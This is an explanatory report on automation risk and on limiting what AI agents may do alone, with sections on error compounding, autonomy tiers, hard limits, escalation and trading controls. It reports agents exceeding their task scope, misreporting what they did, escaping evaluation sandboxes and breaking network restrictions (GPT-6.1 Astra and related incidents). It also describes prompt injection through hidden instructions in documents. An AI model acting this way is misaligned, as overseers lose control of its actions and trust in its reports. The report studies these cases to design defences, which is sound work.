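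An average error rate conceals this danger. If errors in 5,000 daily letters are independent and 1% of letters are wrong, the daily number of errors has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, so almost every day brings between 30 and 70. If errors tend to occur together, the spread is wider:

standard deviation = √(n × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of letters, q the share that are wrong and ρ the correlation between any two letters' errors. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the number of wrong letters from 7 to 50. With ρ = 1, the agency sends no wrong letters on 99 days out of 100 and 5,000 wrong letters on the other. The average error rate is still 1%, but a test on any of the 99 good days would find no errors.

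Extra checks help only if they don't share the error's cause. A second copy of the same model, given the same outdated limit, will approve the same wrong letters. Similarly, Citigroup's order value and its warning both failed when one price feed went down. Separate organisations can also share a cause. Robodebt's averaging rule gave wrong results nationwide for people with uneven earnings, and trading agents at different firms may all sell in response to the same news.

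### Through the system's next input

Sometimes an action changes the information the system uses to choose its next one. Suppose the agent writes to an old address demanding £100 that nobody owes. It gets no reply, treats the silence as a refusal to pay, and writes to the same address a fortnight later demanding 10% more. If it repeats this every fortnight, it will be demanding £345 after six months. Each later letter follows correctly from a record that the agent's own first mistake produced.

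If each round multiplies the error by a factor g, then:

error after m rounds = first error × gᵐ

In the example g is 1.1, so the error grows. If g is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks. An insulin pump's control formula is designed to shrink errors in this way, although a false sensor reading can prevent this. The faster a system acts, the more rounds it completes before the error is detected. An agent that added 10% every hour would multiply the demand almost tenfold in a day.

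A language-model agent's errors can also compound within a single task. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, point out that one wrong action can change what the agent encounters later. For example, an agent that moves a file to the wrong folder may conclude that the file is missing and create a new, empty one.

An accuracy test on stored cases can't reveal feedback, because the stored cases don't change in response to the agent. Detecting feedback requires observing the system over time, which researchers have rarely done. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025, and found that only 5% included any measurement over time.

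### From one system to another

Errors can also spread beyond the system. Suppose the agent wrongly records that someone owes £500 in a database that other organisations use. Even if those organisations' programs work as designed, an employer's payroll program could deduct money from the person's wages, a bank's program could refuse them a loan, and a landlord's screening program could reject them for a tenancy.

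Uncertainty tends to get lost when one system passes data to another. The agent may have estimated an 80% chance that the person owed the money, but the database has only a field for the amount, so the bank's program receives a debt of £500 with no probability attached. The program's designers may also have assumed that a government agency checks its figures before publishing them.

If the agency's record reaches three systems, and each passes it to two more, one wrong letter leaves ten records to correct. For 1,500 wrong letters, that makes 15,000 records, most of them in organisations the agency may not know about. Withdrawing the letter fixes only the agency's own copy. Errors also take longer to detect, because the rejected tenant will complain to the landlord, who has no reason to suspect the agency.

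In the harm formula, this route raises both the loss per action and the share that nobody can undo. A deployer cannot estimate either without knowing who receives the output and what they do with it.

### Separating failure from harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a Bayesian framework that separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that automation lets the failure do harm:

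expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance of a failure. P(H | F, A) is the chance of harm given a failure and a degree of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah score how much authority the software has, how hard it is to override and how slowly failures are detected, then set A to the highest score. "Bayesian" means revising the estimates as evidence about incidents accumulates.

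Harm can follow a failure or occur without one, so P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F | A) + P(H | no F, A) × P(no F | A). If harm never occurs without a failure, the second term is zero. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate is the same at every degree of automation, so they replace P(F | A) with P(F). Multiplying by the average loss gives the formula. If every failed output that takes effect does harm, P(H | F, A) is the share of failed outputs not caught.

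In the worked example, a lender decides 1,000 applications a month. The example assumes that 3% of decisions involve a failure and that each harmful decision costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures go through, which makes 25.5 harmful decisions and a loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% go through, which makes 4.5 harmful decisions and a loss of $225,000. On these assumptions, review costing $100,000 a month would prevent $1,050,000 in monthly losses.

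These inputs are invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. At that rate, the lender would have 25.9 harmful decisions a month, slightly more than under high automation, and would pay $100,000 for the review. Loan officers may well do better than people approving a coding agent's commands, but the lender would have to measure their catch rate.

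Assuming that P(F) doesn't depend on automation lets a firm improve the model and the controls separately. The assumption is plausible when one team finishes the model before another decides how to deploy it, but Srivastava and Sah acknowledge several ways it can fail. A firm may test a system more thoroughly because nobody will review its decisions, or less thoroughly, as they suspect happened at Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Greater volume also brings in more unusual cases. In the lending example, if those cases raised the failure rate from 3% to 4%, harmful decisions under high automation would rise from 25.5 to 34. If extra testing instead halved the rate from 3% to 1.5%, they would fall to about 13.

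Feedback is another reason to doubt the assumption, since an unreviewed system's earlier mistakes can enter its later inputs. The average loss may also depend on automation, because several wrong actions can build on one another before anyone notices. The formula still holds if P(F | A) replaces P(F) and the average loss also depends on A, but a firm can then no longer assume that changing the degree of automation leaves the other terms unchanged.

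Srivastava and Sah offer no empirical test, and a simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed decisions would mislead, because organisations tend to automate their easiest cases first. A fairer test would randomly assign similar cases to be handled with or without review, then check a sample of outputs from each group before any reviewer had corrected them. This test would still miss slow changes. The clerk may have been phoning people about odd entries and correcting their files, which kept later drafts accurate. If the error rate rose gradually from 1% to 1.5% after those calls stopped, the agent would send 2,250 wrong letters in 30 days instead of 1,500.

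## Deciding what the agent may do alone, and enforcing the limits

An agency that expects 1,500 wrong letters a month can let the agent send appointment reminders, where a mistake means someone has to make a phone call, and hold payment demands for a person to review, because a wrong demand for £20,000 could cost someone their savings. To do this, the agency needs a way to sort actions into those the agent may take alone and those a person must review, and a way to enforce those limits that doesn't rely on the agent to follow them.

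### A procedure for sorting actions

Each action goes into one of four groups:

- Act alone: the action takes effect and goes into a log, which somebody samples later.
- Act and report: the action takes effect, and a named person hears about it soon enough to reverse it.
- Ask first: nothing happens until a person approves.
- Never: the agent has no means of doing it.

"Payments" is too broad a category to classify as one action, because it covers both a £20 refund to a customer's card and a £20,000 transfer to a stranger. The deployer should list each action with its maximum size and possible recipients, and then answer six questions.

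1. Can the system see the facts that matter? If a careful reviewer would need something that isn't in the data, the agent should ask first.
2. How large is the worst single loss? This means the worst the permission allows, however unlikely. If nobody could bear or repair that loss, the deployer should shrink the permission or remove it.
3. Can somebody undo the action, and for how long?
4. How soon would an error show?
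5. Can the affected person object in time? People can dispute a letter they receive, but not a rejection they never hear about.
6. Could a person react fast enough to approve the action? If not, asking first is impossible, and the agent must either act within hard limits or not act at all.

Acting and reporting is suitable only if there is time to put things right:

time until the error shows + time needed to reverse it < time during which reversal still works

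Suppose a letter sent in error warns that an agency will deduct money from someone's wages in 28 days. If the recipient opens and disputes it on day 3, and the agency needs 10 days to check the objection and cancel the deduction, they lose no wages. If the letter goes to an old address, they first learn of the problem when their pay is short on day 30. The deployer should assume the second case when working out whether errors can be corrected in time, since people who have moved are the ones who would be harmed.

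Here are six decisions, two from each sector, with my suggested group for each.

| Decision | Can somebody undo it? | When would an error show? | Worst single loss | Does the system see the facts? | Can the affected person object in time? | Could a person approve fast enough? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $100 of a share the customer named | Yes, at the new price | Same day | About $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Act and report |
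| Send a customer's cash to a new bank account | Rarely | Days later | The whole balance | No, it can't tell who controls the account | No | Yes | Never |
| Adjust insulin within the pump's limits | No, though the wearer can eat sugar | Minutes to hours | Dangerously low glucose | Mostly | Only when awake | No | Act alone |
| Renew blood-pressure tablets at the same dose | Until the patient takes them | Weeks or months | Serious harm from a drug that no longer suits the patient | Only with recent tests and a full list of medicines | Only if the patient knows what has changed | Yes | Ask first |
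| Remind a debtor of an agreed instalment | Yes | When the letter arrives | One instalment paid twice | Yes, if payments appear promptly | Yes | Yes | Act and report |
| Demand repayment of a benefit | The money, but not the hardship | Weeks later, or never | Thousands of pounds | Often not | Only if the letter arrives | Yes | Ask first |

The insulin pump acts alone even though most of the answers weigh against letting it do so, because the wearer needs its adjustments and nobody could approve every one. Its safety therefore depends on its dose limits. Adding the answers into a score would hide this.

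An action's group can also change. A $50,000 share purchase belongs under "ask first", and a prescription renewal could move to "act and report" if the system reliably received the patient's test results.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its own IT support requests in a similar way. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, though the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

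Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if an impostor requested the reset, undoing it doesn't take back what the impostor read while logged in. A deployer should ask whether anyone can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

### How much should people approve?

People who agree on these questions can still disagree about how many actions belong under "ask first". Some people think a person should approve every consequential action, because only a person can understand the context, refuse, and be held responsible for the result.

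In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping people in control, although they don't demand approval of each act. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, and prefer semi-autonomous agents that people still partly control. Their argument starts from a five-level scale of how much of a program the model controls. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the fifth, the agent writes new code and may get around such limits in a way no developer foresaw.

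They also argue that a list of safe operations is poor protection, because harmless operations can combine into a harmful one, and that an agent with access to a bank account for shopping could also empty it. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against these risks. As a historical example, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

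Mitchell and colleagues base this on a review of research and product claims. They don't measure how often the harms occur or how much human control reduces them. The people who checked the missile warning had independent evidence and a strong reason to examine it, which is rarely true of someone approving an agent's fortieth command. The line Mitchell and colleagues draw has also become harder to apply, because coding agents that write and run new code are now ordinary products, and whether one counts as fully autonomous depends on how firmly its constraints hold.

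Regulators tend to favour matching human oversight to risk. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. It asks deployers to estimate how bad an error would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on factors such as reversibility and access to sensitive data, and likelihood on factors such as the agent's autonomy and its exposure to outside systems. People then approve actions at a few checkpoints, which cover high-stakes and irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median) and anything the user has asked to see.

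The DRCF also wants clear thresholds for when an agent must get approval, such as when it would need payment details. It hopes that well-chosen permissions will reduce "consent fatigue", the equivalent of alert fatigue for permission requests. According to the DRCF, UK data protection law already requires human supervision when a system processes personal information and its decisions could have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

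Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, uses graded permissions. By default it reads files without asking but needs permission to change them, and that permission lasts for one session. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later, similar command looks riskier.

Somebody must assign the risk grade before seeing the case, so if an agency wrongly grades a type of letter as low-risk, every letter of that type goes out unreviewed. IMDA collected these practices from companies and government agencies but didn't compare accident rates with and without them.

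Others think that engineered limits protect better than approvals people click through. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues from Anthropic's approval figures that the human in the loop is not working as a meaningful safety control. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that financial agents become valuable as firms find more actions they can safely delegate. On this view, limits have economic value because good ones let an agent do more.

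Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can't do dangerous things, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. Anthropic instead used the automated classifier that outperformed its human testers. It reports that business customers who adopted the classifier complete about 25% more code changes, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. But unlike a fixed limit on what the agent can reach, a classifier relies on judgement, which can be wrong. According to Hyrax, a software website, Anthropic has left the feature off by default for its largest business customers.

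The disagreement depends partly on facts that somebody could check:

- Do people catch errors when they receive few requests? Graded oversight assumes that they do. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, but the test did not cover rare, expensive decisions by people with something to lose.
- Can a deployer list the harmful actions in advance? Limits stop only what somebody has specified, and Mitchell and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee the combinations.
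- Do limits hold when an agent looks for a way round them?
- How much of the benefit would approval remove for the task in question?

For long streams of small actions, the evidence favours limits, because a limit works as well on the 5,000th action as on the first. Human approval makes more sense for the few actions where a person is likely to know something the system doesn't. Neither approval nor engineered limits resolve the problem Mitchell and colleagues raise about combinations.

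### Enforcing limits outside the model

A hard limit is one that separate software or hardware enforces and the agent cannot change. For example, the payment system can reject any payment above £500, whatever the agent decides. A written instruction such as "never pay more than £500" is less reliable, because the agent may misread it, lose track of it in a long task or act against it. IMDA likewise advises deployers to block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

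The first hard limit is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the tools and data its task needs. An agent that writes benefit letters needs to read the case it is writing about and fill in a template, but it doesn't need to open other people's cases or change anyone's bank details. IMDA adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves.

Least privilege is easier to enforce with narrow tools. A tool that sends one type of letter can do only that, while an agent that controls a web browser can do almost anything its user can do online. Stein found that general-purpose tools such as browser control drove the growth in agents' use of action tools, so many deployers seem to be making least privilege harder to enforce.

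Giving the agent its own account, instead of its owner's login, makes its actions identifiable in the records and limits how much it can lose. If an investor puts $1,000 into the agent's account and the account can't borrow or sell short, the agent can't lose more than $1,000.

Deployers can also restrict who the agent can deal with. An agent that can pay only 30 approved suppliers may still pay the wrong one, but it can't pay anyone off the list. Someone other than the agent has to control the list, because otherwise the agent could pay anyone by adding them to it.

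Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it, but the delay only helps if someone or something checks the action before it takes effect. For example, an agency could hold each day's letters until the next morning, when a program compares their number and total value with those of a normal day.

The check must also be independent of the agent. A program that recalculates each debt from payroll records can catch an error in the agent's figures, but one that reads the agent's summary will probably repeat it.

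Terminal 3, a data-privacy company whose payroll agent appears in IMDA's framework, combines several of these limits. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also keeps names, salaries and account numbers from the agent, which receives only reference codes. This is the company's own description, and it includes no test results. A ceiling on the total also wouldn't catch errors that leave the total unchanged, such as swapping two employees' salaries.

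### Why a cap on each action is not enough

An agent's mandate is what it has been told to achieve, the means it may use and the limits it must stay within. Gong asks whether every economically important step stayed within the mandate. But a program that checks each step separately can approve them all and still let the agent violate its mandate.

Suppose an investor wants no more than $20,000 in computer-chip companies and caps each order at $5,000. The agent can place one order a minute, and the US stock market is open for six and a half hours a day, or 390 minutes. If the account has enough money or credit, the most it could buy in a day is:

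| Limits in force | Orders | Largest total purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per order | 390 | $1,950,000 |
| $5,000 per order and 10 orders an hour | 65 | $325,000 |
| Both, plus $20,000 in total | 4 at full size | $20,000 |

In the first row, every order passes its check, yet the investor ends up with almost 100 times the intended exposure. A rate limit reduces this a great deal but still allows 16 times the intended exposure. Only the limit on the running total keeps exposure within what the investor wanted.

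A running total can also go wrong. If it resets every day, the agent can buy $100,000 of shares in a five-day week. The investor cares about how much the account holds, so the check before each order should be:

value already held + value of orders not yet completed + value of the new order ≤ $20,000

Two orders that arrive together can exceed a limit even if each would pass alone. Suppose the account holds $18,000 of these shares, and two orders for $2,000 arrive at the same moment. Both checks start from $18,000, add $2,000 and pass, so the account ends up with $22,000, which is over the limit. To prevent this, the program must reserve the money for one order before it checks the next.

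The total must cover everything that could lose value together. If the investor sets a separate $5,000 limit for each of ten chip companies, the agent can buy $50,000 of shares that may all fall on the same news. Similarly, two agents with a $20,000 limit each can buy $40,000 between them. Most firms will therefore need a single total across all agents and accounts. Pre-trade controls in financial markets work on a similar principle.

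A limit on totals can't catch some risky combinations of permissions. For example, an agent that can both read customers' records and send email can email those records to a stranger. The deployer has to look for such pairs when granting permissions, because each permission is useful and looks harmless on its own.

### What language-model agents add to the problem

Language-model agents take their goals from language, so a sentence in their input can give them a new goal. This creates risks that a fixed rule or control formula, such as an insulin pump's, doesn't have, though older automation needs hard limits too.

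An agent can misread a mandate. An investor who tells it to "get out of anything involved in the fraud investigation" may mean one company's shares, but the agent might also sell a pension fund that has 2% of its money in that company. Limits on size reduce the damage but don't correct the misunderstanding. IMDA suggests having the agent summarise its understanding and ask for clarification before it proceeds. The summary should contain names and numbers, such as "sell up to 200 shares of this company and nothing else", because a vague summary can repeat the misunderstanding. A person can then approve the interpretation once, before the agent makes hundreds of unreviewed decisions based on it.

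Agents can also take instructions from the wrong person. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded document. The DRCF says this works because language models can't tell a developer's or user's instructions from malicious input. For example, someone who owes money could send the agency a document with a hidden instruction to mark the debt as paid.

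Stein points out that an attack can work only if the agent encounters the hidden instruction and has the tools to carry it out. Criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fewer of these attacks may succeed against better models, but a deployer who can't rule them out should assume that some will work.

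One defence is to split the job between two agents. The first reads the outside material and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a date and an amount. The second acts on the form and never receives the original text. IMDA recommends structured messages like this between agents to reduce unintended instructions. A field that accepts only numbers can't carry an instruction to email someone's file, but the attacker can still supply a false amount, so the agency must check it against its own records.

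Agents can also exceed their authority when no one is attacking them. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for longer tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

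The model had also improved in a way customers want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. This makes sense, because a refused permission is also an obstacle to finishing the task.

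These press accounts don't report how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured this for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the earlier model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs it continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

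OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests, and the institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The 29.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would place an unauthorised trade. The tests do show that stating the limits plainly isn't enough to enforce them, and that a newer model can be worse at respecting limits than the one it replaces. A deployer who changes the model should repeat the tests before keeping the same permissions.

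In other incidents, agents reached real systems. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents interacted inappropriately with US and Australian government websites. In another case, agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, according to Mint, an agent that was supposed to work offline during training got through a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. A trading agent placing one order a minute would have placed about 150 orders between the alert and the shutdown.

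Limits outside the model can fail too, so deployers should test them by attempting forbidden actions. Adding a second limit of a different kind also helps. For example, an agent that gets past a network restriction still can't spend money from an empty account.

"Act and report" protects against mistakes only if the person who must reverse them finds out about them. An agent's own report may be inaccurate, as some of GPT-6.1 Astra's were, so the report should come from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the broker's record of completed trades or the print room's list of letters.

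### When the agent should hand over a case

Some actions are usually routine but occasionally not. The agent can take these alone unless a stated condition is met, when it must hand the case to a person, which is called escalation. For example, an agency might let the agent send demands below £200 but require it to pass larger ones to an officer.

An escalation rule must specify the condition that triggers it, the person who receives the case, the information that person will see and what happens if nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing the action when supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers it. This works for a payment, which can usually wait until morning, but it would be a bad rule for an insulin pump, because withholding insulin is also dangerous.

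The condition for referring letters to officers also determines the officers' workload. If 2% of 5,000 daily letters are referred and each takes six minutes to review, the agency needs ten hours of work a day. At 10% it needs 50 hours. With too few officers, letters will pile up or officers will start approving them unread. An agency that can't afford enough officers should send fewer letters instead of raising the threshold for review.

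Amounts, unusual patterns and repeated failures make good conditions because ordinary software can detect them. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company mentioned in IMDA's framework, ends its questionnaire agent's attempt if the answer fails automated checks three times. The agent's own confidence is a weaker condition, because an agent that matches a fraud report to the wrong company may be entirely confident, and a rule based on confidence would then not catch the error.

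Even a well-written rule fails if the system never receives the information the rule depends on. Suppose Robodebt had included a rule that sent a case to an officer whenever someone's earnings varied greatly during the year. The tax data contained only one annual figure, so A$26,000 earned in six months looked the same as A$26,000 earned over twelve. The rule would never have sent anyone's case to an officer, and managers might have taken the lack of referrals as evidence that few people had uneven earnings.

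Missing information can also be a reason to refer a case to a person. A rule that sent cases to an officer whenever the fortnightly figures were absent would have stopped the averaging. A prescription system can escalate when a kidney test is more than a year old. For each rule, the deployer should write down which field it reads and what happens if that field is blank or out of date. The system must not replace a blank with a number, as Citigroup's software did when it used −1 for a missing price.

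Outdated information can mislead an agent as much as missing information. Cyber Sierra found that its agent drew on expired documents, so the company added version numbers and expiry dates to its documents and had software select only the current ones.

These rules still cover only facts that somebody thought to ask for. If a clerk used to learn from phone calls that a claimant was in hospital, and the database has no field for it, no rule about missing fields will help. The best way to find such gaps is to read the notes on what human reviewers caught and how they knew. The agency can also check with the affected person before it acts, for instance by sending them the earnings figures to correct before it demands any money. Someone then has to read the replies, and silence can't count as agreement, because some of the people who don't reply never got the letter.

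## Letting software place trades

Financial firms have long had to put external limits on their trading software because it sends orders too fast for people to approve each one. They place controls at several points between the software's decision and the final payment, and each catches a different kind of mistake.

### One order from signal to settlement

Suppose a program at an investment firm responds to a falling share price by ordering 1,000 shares at $50 each, for a total of $50,000. Before the order leaves the firm, separate software checks it against limits. The limits below are illustrative, since each firm sets its own.

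| Control | Orders it blocks | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Those priced too far from the market | Below $47.50 or above $52.50 |
| Maximum order size | Single orders that are unusually large | $100,000 |
| Duplicate check | Repeats of an order just sent | Same share, size and price within a second |
| Credit limit | Those the customer or the firm couldn't pay for | $2 million of unsettled purchases |
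| Position limit | Those that would build too large a holding | 20,000 shares, counting open orders |
| Message-rate limit | Those that arrive too quickly | 50 new, changed or cancelled orders a second |

An order that passes goes to a router, a program that may split it into smaller orders and send them to several exchanges. The exchanges then run their own checks. In the UK, the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to block orders that fall outside a price band or are unusually large. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* also requires venues to have ways to manage volatility. The best known is the circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a sharp price move. A pause in one share protects everyone trading it, but it doesn't limit what a faulty program buys in other shares.

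If something goes wrong, the firm can use a kill function to cancel all its orders that haven't traded, but this doesn't reverse completed trades. In the US, settlement, when the shares and the money change hands, normally happens one business day after the trade. The firm can use that day to compare its records with the exchange's, but it is already bound to pay. An exchange may cancel some obviously mistaken trades, though the firm can't count on it.

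The checks in the table limit how much money a bad decision can lose, but they don't detect bad decisions. If the program has matched a news story to the wrong company, its order for 1,000 shares at the market price will still pass every check.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The errors it made one morning are the best-documented failure of trading controls, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

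Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg without it. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace the old code on all eight of the router's servers.

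| Time (New York) | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician fails to copy the new code to one of the eight servers | A second technician checking the installation |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | An internal system starts sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled"; staff receive 97 before the market opens | Treating the emails as alarms, with 89 minutes to spare |
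| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server keeps sending child orders for parent orders that are already full | Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| At the open | Senior staff see a large position building up in one account | An automatic block at the account's $2 million limit |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which makes them run Power Peg too | A written rule to disconnect the router before repairing it |
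| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops sending orders | |

Only 212 parent orders went through the faulty code. They produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million, a little more than the $440 million Srivastava and Sah give.

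Staff misunderstood the cause, and their attempted repair made things worse. They removed the new code, which must have seemed sensible because they had just installed it. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, and without the new code, that setting switched on Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its engineers worked on the router while it was still trading.

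The most direct protection would have been a check inside the router before each child order:

shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ size of the parent order

If a parent order of 1,000 shares were split into child orders of 100, this would block the eleventh child order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't send this information to the router.

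A limit on total exposure would have worked almost as quickly. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. Knight's purchases and short sales came to about $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect within the first second.

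Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. The screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Even so, a person with clear authority to disconnect the router could have greatly reduced the loss. If the loss grew at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million.

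Knight had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price. It didn't apply to any of the 212 parent orders, because it excluded orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether other systems could send wrong orders. Similarly, staff doing its compliance review mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

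Leftover functions are also a danger in language-model agents. If a company stops using an agent's refund tool but leaves it connected, a reworded instruction could cause the agent to use it again months later, when nobody remembers how it works. Knight's router followed fixed rules, so the case doesn't show how often language models make mistakes.

### What the rules require

The US rule that Knight broke was already in force. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and Knight had been required to comply since July 2011. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

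The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or give customers access to one, to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits. These limits apply to the total for each customer and for the firm. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, whether individually or combined over a short period. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer can't loosen them. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

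The EU rules go into more detail on testing and supervision. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that uses trading algorithms must:

- test them in an environment separate from live trading, and have a person chosen by senior management authorise each release or substantial update
- set limits in advance on the number of products, orders and exchanges an algorithm can use, and on its positions
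- block orders that breach price bands, maximum sizes or message limits
- switch a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on
- have a kill function, and know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order
- have both the trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds
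- test every year whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months

The limit on repeated executions is particularly relevant to Knight, whose router had no procedure for stopping itself when it behaved abnormally. The regulation also lets a firm override a block only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk team has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. Citigroup's trader, by contrast, could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, and did so.

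The EU regulation requires firms to test their trading algorithms, except those that only make investment decisions and leave a person to carry out the trades by non-automated means. A firm that buys its software from someone else remains fully responsible for meeting the rules.

Neither set of rules sets a maximum size for an order or a position. The firm chooses its own limits, and a generous limit may satisfy an inspector without preventing much. A firm can also have a rule, a review and a signed certificate and still lack the control it needs, as Knight did. Its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the certificate didn't state that its controls complied.

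### Private investors with their own agents

In 2026, several US brokers made it easy for private customers to connect a language-model agent to a trading account. Robinhood launched its version on 27 May. Even when the customer has turned off trade approvals, the agent can trade only in a separate account, and a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times reports that the customer is notified of every trade. Robinhood (2026) says that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

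The separate account limits the agent's trading, but Robinhood still lets the agent read the balances, holdings, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. An agent that followed a hidden instruction on a web page couldn't sell shares in the customer's other accounts, but it might reveal what the customer owns.

The separate account is also a weaker limit on losses if it allows borrowing. Robinhood built its own agent on a model from Anthropic, and its terms for employees testing the agent allowed them to open a margin account, where losses can exceed the deposit. If a customer deposits $1,000 and the agent borrows another $1,000 to buy $2,000 of shares, a 60% fall leaves the shares worth $800. The customer has then lost the whole deposit and owes $200.

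Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool that places the order. A customer who has turned approvals off should therefore tell the agent to simulate each order before placing it, and should check the account's history to see whether it does. This instruction is still a weaker safeguard than a hard limit, because the agent may not follow it.

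Robinhood's customers had opened about 150,000 accounts for agents by late September, about twice the more than 70,000 that The Information reported for early July. That was still equal to only about 0.5% of the number of funded customers that Robinhood (2026) reported for the end of September. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) cites a company figure of nearly 30 million tool queries a day, or about 200 per account. But looking up a price is also a tool query, so the figure doesn't show how much the agents trade.

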